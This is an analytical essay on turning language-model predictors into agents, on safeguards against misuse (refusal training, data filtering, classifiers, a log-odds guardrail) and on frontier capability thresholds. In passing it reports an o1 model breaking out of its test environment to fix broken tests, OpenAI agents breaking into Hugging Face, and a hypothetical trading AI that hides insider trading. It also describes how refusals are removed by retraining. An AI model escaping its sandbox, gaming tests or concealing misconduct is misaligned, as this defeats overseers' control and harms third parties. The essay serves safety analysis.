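With enough attempts, a model could also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound solution. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

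That is good evidence about mathematics problems, but it is less relevant to agents. A high score at 128 attempts is useful only if the user can tell which attempt was right and the failures do no harm. A programmer can run 128 versions of a program against a test, but the car seller can't make 128 opening offers to the same buyer. An agent's success depends heavily on whether each step works the first time. If training raises the success rate of each step from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

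### Better answers without training

A user can recover some of that reliability just by choosing the model's outputs differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew much better answers from small models without training them, giving them examples, or telling them whether an answer was right.

Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single complete solution. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 but leads to three different solutions, each with a probability of 0.2. Lowering the temperature favours the more probable opening, and at the setting Karan and Du used, the model would choose B 84 per cent of the time. Their method instead favours the most probable complete solution. It raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power and rescales, so the model chooses A 84 per cent of the time. This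 helps with reasoning because some promising first steps lead only to several doubtful conclusions.

The method uses an approximation because nobody can list every possible solution. The model writes a passage, and a program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything from there. The program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one. It does this ten times for each block of text.

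The results for one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were as follows (percentage correct on a single final answer).

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, the new sampling method recovered about 87 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature alone recovered about two-thirds. The sampling method did better than reinforcement learning at programming, but the reinforcement-learning model had been trained only on mathematics. The largest gap was with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 73.2 per cent on programming with the sampling method and 13.4 per cent after reinforcement learning. That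 model had scored 21.3 per cent with neither, so reinforcement learning had evidently made it worse, and the comparison overstates the sampling method's advantage.

The method generated almost nine times as much text per mathematics problem as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that this takes about as much computation as one round of reinforcement learning on the same number of problems, with eight attempts at each. Unlike training, which is done once, the method requires this extra computation for every answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) later cut the delay more than tenfold, and *Power-SMC* (2026) ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original method at similar accuracy.

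These experiments show that a base model's ordinary output can badly understate its ability, which is a problem for anyone testing one. But they used small models and questions with a single answer, so they don't show that clever sampling would make a good agent.

### Tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might add more when a model interacts with its surroundings over several turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) tested this on models that use tools, varying the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each. On tasks where each search depended on what the last one found, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew as both got more attempts. On simpler tasks, the results matched the earlier finding.

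*KARL* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents that search through documents. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with sixteen. This is weaker evidence of new ability, because sixteen attempts are few compared with the tens or hundreds that base models often needed to catch up in the mathematics tests. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, may also have had training beyond prediction before the first round.

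The disagreement between these studies may be smaller than it seems. Suppose a task needs five searches in a row and the base model picks the right one 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the task once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even with 1,000 attempts it will almost always fail. If training raises the success rate to 60 per cent per search, the agent will complete the task about 8 per cent of the time, and 50 attempts will nearly always be enough. Training would only have made the model more likely to choose searches it could already make, but a test of the whole task would show an ability that the base model appeared to lack.

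*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the answer also depends on the order of training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model improved its scores on school mathematics, whether it had one attempt at each problem or 32, so the training did more than make its existing abilities more reliable. Base models that did better over many attempts also did better after reinforcement learning. So even when reinforcement learning adds ability, its results seem to depend on the predictor it starts from.

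Fine-tuning on examples has had mixed results. In Zhai's experiments, fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of multi-step tasks the model could solve, apparently because the model never explored for itself. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where a small model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, could solve problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts they tried. Someone who wants a capable agent may therefore be able to skip reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that has already been through it.

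The evidence suggests that it takes very little work to turn a capable predictor into a mediocre agent, but a good deal more to turn it into one that can be trusted with a long task, at least with the models of 2025 and 2026. A predictor that was more reliable at each step would narrow that gap, even if no one trained it to act.

### Does acting make a model worse at predicting?

Training a model to act may damage its ability to predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) studied models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time for turning base models into assistants. These models had become worse at predicting ordinary text, and they remained worse even after the researchers fine-tuned them on prediction again.

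The paper's explanation is that an agent has to be able to predict itself. Someone writing a long report needs to know roughly what the later chapters will contain in order to write the first one. The trained models seemed to do something similar by concentrating probability on particular stretches of text, which then served as a plan for the rest. A predictor of other people's writing instead needs to spread its probabilities over everything they might plausibly write. If this is right, better training methods won't remove the trade-off.

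*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model became better at acting after reinforcement learning made it better at predicting how its environment would respond. In one task, the model had to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. Before this training, it wrongly predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before consulting those settings, so it changed the right file. Across a set of such tasks, its prediction accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

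The two results are compatible because they concern predictions of different things. An agent benefits from knowing how a mail server will respond, but it has little use for predicting the full range of what strangers might write on the internet. Training a predictor to act may therefore reduce its breadth while improving the knowledge it uses to get things done. This combination would be bad for safety, since porby's case for goal agnosticism depends on breadth.

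Scaffolding avoids the trade-off because it leaves the model unchanged. "Predicting vs. Acting" suggests that general systems might combine a separate predictor and agent. This would preserve the predictor's accuracy, but any improvement to the predictor would also immediately make the attached agent more capable.

### The incentive to build agents

Whether people will turn predictors into agents depends on what they gain by it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that an AI that only gives people answers will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than one that acts on its own.

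If a task takes 60 steps and a model needs ten seconds for each, an agent finishes it in ten minutes. If a person also spends five minutes checking and carrying out each step, the same task takes more than five hours.

The claim about intelligence rests on Gwern's view that all problems are reinforcement learning problems. Even a scientist who only wants to understand something has to decide what to read, which experiment to run and when to give up, and she gets better at this by seeing how her decisions turn out. Zhai's results fit this view fairly well, since reinforcement learning helped most on tasks where the model had to decide what to look for next.

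"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" adds that competition between companies, and between countries that want military advantage, selects for more autonomous systems. In the paper's view, only global coordination can overcome this pressure. It expresses hope that a safe predictor would make coordination easier by providing many of the benefits.

porby grants that competition favours a working optimiser, and he accepts in answer to question 33 of the *FAQ* that even a small increase in agency often helps with a wide range of tasks. He still objects that people are bad at aiming an optimiser at what they want. He imagines someone training a simulated two-legged figure by giving it 100 points if it ever reaches a distant spot and nothing otherwise. If the simulation has a bug that launches the figure sideways at Mach 7, training may well find it, and the result would be useless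 to an owner who wanted something that walks.

In answer to question 11, he argues that such disappointments will be obvious long before anyone builds a dangerous optimiser, because weak systems produce them too. Developers will see that they get better results from a model that can work out what they meant.

A commenter answered with the example of a trading firm that wants an AI to maximise its profits without human supervision. The AI might discover insider trading and, if it hid its tracks well, make the firm money at other investors' expense. Or the firm might be overconfident and regret it too late. porby replied that such behaviour is possible but not necessarily easy for a system to find. He expects many small, visible failures before any severe one, and thinks that these, together with legal liability, would scare irresponsible companies into taking some care.

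The commenter has found a gap in the argument. A badly aimed optimiser deters its owner only if the owner suffers when it goes wrong. The figure that flies off at Mach 7 is useless to the person who trained it, but the trading system is still useful to its owner because only other people suffer when it goes wrong.

Other critics think that if turning a goalless model into an agent is easy and brings wealth and power, somebody will do it, and it won't help much if most developers hold back. porby doesn't really dispute that people will build agents. In the *FAQ* he recommends using goal agnostic systems as a foundation for building other agents, because the predictor's understanding of what people mean can help direct them. But he doubts that anyone will profit from building agents that pursue a narrow target regardless of the consequences.

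By 2026, Gwern's commercial prediction looks right. Leading companies build and sell agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book warning about superintelligence, explains that they do so because it makes business sense and users want them. This doesn't refute porby, since today's agents still begin as predictors and are not single-minded maximisers. In 2023 he put the chance at about 70 per cent that roughly goal agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman ability in a usable form and that the industry will drift towards them. The initial predictive training still fits that forecast, but the heavy reinforcement learning that follows fits it much less well.

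This was the kind of training that worried him. He writes in a footnote that rewarding a model only for distant success used to fail completely but succeeds more often when the model is already very capable, and that each improvement could tempt developers to go further. He still suspected that a model trained this way would become useless before it became dangerous. So far such models have remained useful enough to sell, and companies have continued to build agents even after noticing the failures he predicted. In one case from the same supplement, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

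How little work it takes to turn a predictor into an agent also affects when the danger arrives. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls tool-like models an accelerant for agents, because the first person to build a good agent could plug all of the models' planning ability into it at once. The post considers the odd conclusion that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive while there is less ability to plug in. This worry has partly passed at the leading companies, which now turn each new predictor into an agent themselves and find out early what it can do. It still fully applies to a very capable predictor that its developers have deliberately not turned into an agent, because nobody would know what it could do as one until someone tried.

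## What prevents misuse when the model has no reason to refuse?

A predictor that hasn't been made into an agent still answers questions, and it has no reason to refuse dangerous ones. Whether a model refuses depends on its propensities, meaning how likely it is to use a capability in a particular way in a given range of situations. Developers give assistants a propensity to refuse through further training. A pure predictor doesn't get that training, and it has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse.

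### How much does a refusal protect?

A trained assistant will probably refuse to explain how to make a poison, even if it could. A predictor writes whatever text is likely to come next, so if the prompt looks like a page of a toxicology manual, it will tend to write the next page. It may write a refusal if the prompt looks like a conversation with a cautious assistant, but that caution belongs to a simulated character, and a user who controls the whole prompt can choose a different character.

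A refusal can hide a great deal of ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, which OpenAI was about to release, on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts score about 20 per cent on these questions, but the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that rewarded it for complying and for doing well at biology, it scored above the experts. Some of that gain was new ability, but the model already had much of the knowledge.

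The same experiment supports the objection that trained refusals are too weak for their absence to matter much. Training gpt-oss to comply brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that earlier safeguards of this kind usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, and that even harmless training could undo them. Carefully worded prompts can also get past refusals.

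The objection is strong when people have their own copy of a model and can retrain it, but weaker when a company runs the model on its own computers. Users can then only prompt the model, and the company can watch for repeated attempts, so refusals stop careless or unskilled people and slow down the rest. The developer of a pure predictor has to replace refusals with other obstacles, such as gaps in the training data, checks on inputs and outputs, or limits on who can use the model.

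### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

One safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't repeat facts it never learned. To test how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others a program first searched every document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored about half of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

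The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could get 46 per cent of the standard questions right by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Their scores in subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

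The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 24,453 documents about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

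Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding good training material would be harder. The documents and test questions they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. So the protection may depend less on the model than on how hard the missing text is to get.

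An outsider who wanted to restore the viral data missing from Evo 2's training set would need gene sequences, many of which are public, and would not have to pay experts to write anything. The cost of assembling data is therefore a weaker obstacle for genome models than for language models. That obstacle would grow if governments restricted the most sensitive biological data, as some researchers propose.

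### When the user supplies the missing facts

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the text they were given, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two methods withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text.

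O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, since the computer-based uplift study suggests that novices use public information much better with a model's help. On the other hand, the questions with abstracts were easy by design. Each answer was in a single paragraph, where a non-expert could have found it, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model could work out a plan from dozens of papers. A much more capable predictor that understands ordinary biology well might be able to do that.

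A company that runs its own model could make use of this weakness by training the model without the dangerous material, keeping that material in a separate library, and connecting the library only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

### Which dangers can filtering remove?

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, gave the models safety training, and found that some were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on exact scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, so a model cannot learn them once those documents are gone. In their account, rudeness or a willingness to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text.

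If they are right, filtering can remove some of the knowledge that makes refusal necessary, though it cannot train a predictor to refuse. That suits a model without goals fairly well, because much of its danger comes from its knowledge.

It is less clear how well filtering works on the largest models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent and preserved its useful abilities. The drop in raw accuracy is smaller. If guessing would score 25 per cent and the unfiltered model scored 40, for example, the filtered model would score 35.

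When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it halved the text from several biology datasets and filtered out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biology performance. The comparison is loose because the models may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a capable model can learn most of what it needs from half the text.

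More precise filtering gives better results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filtering slowed learning in medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, since one might expect larger models to fill gaps better. But 1.8 billion parameters is still small, and the trend may not hold for a predictor hundreds of times larger.

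Some dual-use abilities, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly. Anthropic raises this problem in its account of GRAM, an early method for controlling access to a model's dual-use abilities. The drug-discovery software is an example, since it had to be able to recognise poisons in order to avoid them.

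### Checking questions and answers

A check outside the model works whether or not the model has values. For example, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier that flags worrying prompts about nuclear technology. They tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, and the agency confirmed that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The test is reasonable evidence that the classifier detects plainly worded requests, but weaker evidence about how well it detects a harmful question split into several innocent-looking ones.

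LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, proposes a check in which the predictor itself would estimate consequences. The safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 must first show that such a predictor can be trusted to make these estimates.

Software rewrites most sources in the training data as records that somebody made a claim. For example, a website that recommends bleach as a medicine becomes "this website claimed that bleach cures infections". The Predictor assigns a separate probability to the statement that bleach cures infections. It therefore learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to imitate them.

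Training must also not depend on the consequences of deploying the model. The same rule keeps a forecaster from learning to cause bank runs. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting Predictor disinterested because training does not reward or penalize it for the effects of its answers.

The guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. The designers name a harmful event, H, such as a mass poisoning. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and the probability of H if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount.

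Suppose the guardrail's limit is a rise of 1 in log-odds, and an answer would raise the chance of a mass poisoning from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The log-odds rise by about 1.6, so the guardrail blocks the answer. Now suppose the chance is already 1 per cent and the answer would raise it to 1.5 per cent. The log-odds rise by only about 0.4, so the guardrail releases the answer, although it adds over twelve times as much risk in absolute terms. The designers would need to set a lower limit for events that are already fairly likely.

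### What the theorem proves

A guardrail is only as good as the estimates it receives, so the last part of the argument concerns the chance that training produces a Predictor that gives it bad ones. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole period of use, by more than a second limit. They then prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

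A model's possible random settings before training give Predictors with different levels of loss. R is the largest share of these Predictors that is dangerous at any one level of loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R is one in a billion and C is one thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users to cause the harm. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. C should be small because training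 contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes, so it could only favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

The chatbot figure is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a model's mistakes often have a common cause. If a Predictor wrongly learned that flattery does no harm, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If the chance of learning this were 1 per cent, the chance of misjudging them all would be close to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R. Researchers could disprove a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by searching for them, but failing to find any would not prove it.

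The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the training data or the Predictor's starting assumptions. Even an ideal Predictor must be safe over the whole period of use, and the check on each answer doesn't guarantee that. An answer that multiplied the odds of H by only 1.001 would pass easily, but 3,000 such answers could multiply them by about 20.

### What the guardrail could do about misuse

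The theorem is about hidden goals. LawZero says in its plain-language account, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. The paper also sets aside hostile prompts. Its abstract says the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", so they do not rule out the conversion loop.

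Misuse also differs from the harms in the theorem, which require the Predictor to be wrong many times in a coordinated way. A person who wants a weapon may need only one correct answer. The safety argument relies mainly on the Predictor's honesty, which makes that answer more useful to him.

The guardrail could still help, because the chance of H after an answer includes the chance that the person who asked will cause it. An honest Predictor should give a high estimate when someone asks for a complete weapon design. An ordinary question about growing viruses is harder to assess. If nearly everyone who asks it is a student, releasing the answer barely changes the chance of H, and the guardrail should let it through even when the rare attacker asks. The Predictor can't distinguish that attacker from the students unless something in the conversation reveals the difference. Checking who the user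 is would supply some of that information.

The guardrail is also separate from the Predictor, which makes it easy to inspect. But someone with full control of the system could easily leave it out, or could use the same estimates to look for the most harmful answers. The guardrail therefore protects people only while a responsible operator controls the Predictor.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, loses control over how the model is used. Anyone can then copy the weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot check prompts, keep records or block an account. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies they have made. A developer that keeps the weights private can add a filter or withdraw the model within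 hours.

Testing only the released version of a model would therefore miss much of the risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify a model after publication. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did this by using OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

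In biology, the retrained model did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field, the level at which a model could, for example, meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

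That conclusion depends heavily on o3, which OpenAI had also placed below "High". But o3 had outscored most expert virologists on practical questions, so a model slightly weaker than o3 still has a lot of knowledge. The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolding and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They say better scaffolding or restoring those documents might have improved the results. Publishing a base model would make the attacker's work slightly easier, because the attacker would have no refusals to train away.

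OpenAI also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already get. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same extra training, so the worst case for those models was probably higher than their scores. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but can mislead over a series. If each new open model were only 3 per cent more capable than the best one before it, every developer could truthfully say that its release changed little, but after ten releases the best open model would be 34 per cent more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also expect that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

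Restricting access to the best private models may only briefly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail private ones by six to twelve months. Keeping a dangerous predictor private would therefore delay wider access to the same abilities by about that long, unless the developers of open models also filtered their training data or withheld their weights.

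## What do today's capability thresholds assume about a model's goals?

Capability thresholds are levels of measured or estimated ability at which a company's rules or a law call for stronger safeguards. Most of the main thresholds would still apply to a model without goals. Those for weapons assume that a person supplies the goal, and those for automated AI research apply even if a model only helps its developer's staff. The thresholds for loss of control come closest to requiring a model with its own goals, but they mostly concern a model's ability to pursue a harmful goal.

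### The rules side by side

Three leading developers have published their own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels."

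The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Companies can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code.

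| Rule | Threshold | What triggers it | Who supplies the aim | Applies without goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | User | Yes |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Ability to replace a scarce specialist | User | Yes |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, wide access, and some capacity for goal-directed action and subterfuge | Model, or whoever directs it | Only as part of an agent |
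| Anthropic | Automated research | Ability to replace research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Developer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help to novices with known threats | User | Yes |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Ability to attack well-defended systems without human help | User | Yes, if it can do so with tools |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Large gains in the speed of AI research | Developer | Yes |
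| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattack and manipulation | Enough help to add severe harm | User | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Faster or automated AI development | Developer | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Instrumental reasoning | Enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control | Model | Possibly, since it concerns ability |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Not considered | Yes |
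| EU Code | Weapons, cyberattack and manipulation | Capability tiers that each company sets | User | Yes |
| EU Code | Loss of control | Capability tiers, to which a company may add propensities | Model, or a system around it | In part |
| SB 53 | Size of model and developer | Over 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Not considered | Yes |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Expert-level help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or serious crimes, or evading control | User for weapons; user or model for the rest | Yes for weapons; otherwise only as part of an agent |

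### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that would significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top universities.

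"Otherwise" here means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI's High level for biology uses a similar fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, the small gains that add up over a series of releases also count.

Both thresholds depend on what a user could accomplish with a model, so a base model could reach either. In practice developers assess finished assistants, but they apply the threshold to the underlying model and the safeguards to the product. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

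Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. The CB-2 finding relied heavily on comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

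The finding is therefore only as strong as the one for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the assessment combined automated tests with human trials and depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is sensible when the two are much alike, and it takes much less work than repeating every trial. But small differences can add up here too, so somebody has to repeat the full assessment regularly. Anthropic published a new assessment in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, this time with evidence from trials.

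In the finding on CB-1, "treats" means that Anthropic applied the safeguards on the assumption that Opus 5.5 could give novices enough help to make a weapon. Anthropic did not have to show that novices can do this with the model, which would take something like the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models.

### Cyberattack

A model with tools reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Alternatively, it reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal. The second test clearly allows the goal to come from outside the model.

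A predictor could not carry out an attack without scaffolding, so the threshold applies to the model and its tools together. A developer would have to build the combined system to find out whether a goalless model had reached the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, citing expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days that indicated significant advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding. Eleven days later, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

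The August announcement was a precaution, because OpenAI had failed to rule out an ability, which is a weaker finding than demonstrating it. The announcement was based on what Astra could do and did not claim that Astra wanted to attack anyone. OpenAI discussed Astra's abilities separately from the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but gave both as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training. The incident was evidence about how OpenAI's models behave, and a model with a record of good behaviour can still reach the Critical level.

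OpenAI's framework does account for misalignment in its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. A high cybersecurity score is therefore partly a warning that the model would be hard to contain if it were misaligned. If a model had no goals, some of those safeguards would be less necessary, but the ones against malicious users would be as necessary as before.

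Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, but the company still tests for it. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Anthropic card, and the company temporarily set its filters to block more requests than it eventually intends to. Anthropic therefore has safeguards even without a threshold, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to.

SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight and that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This wording fits an agent much better than a predictor. If an extortionist asks a model for code that breaks into a power grid and then runs it himself, the attack would probably fall outside the clause because a human was in charge throughout.

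### Manipulation

The frameworks differ most on manipulation. Google DeepMind's has a level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, while Anthropic's policy has no such level. OpenAI used to track persuasion, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion partly calls for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

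The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The document OpenAI wrote for the new laws has a risk tier for manipulation, but the older framework that OpenAI says it builds on has no such category.

A manipulator can supply the aim and use a predictor to write the messages, so these rules don't depend on a model's goals. Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

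But in the EU Code, manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do. The newspaper forecast that causes a bank run would probably not count, because it is honest and not meant to distort anything. The thresholds mainly cover attacks, takeovers and accelerating research, so they don't cover most harms from performative predictions.

### Automated AI research

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

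The doubling refers to results, not to researchers' productivity. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

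Since July 2026, the policy has also excluded cases where AI helps a great deal but overall progress isn't speeding up. If models doubled the pace of research while other factors halved it, progress would stay at its old rate and the threshold would not apply.

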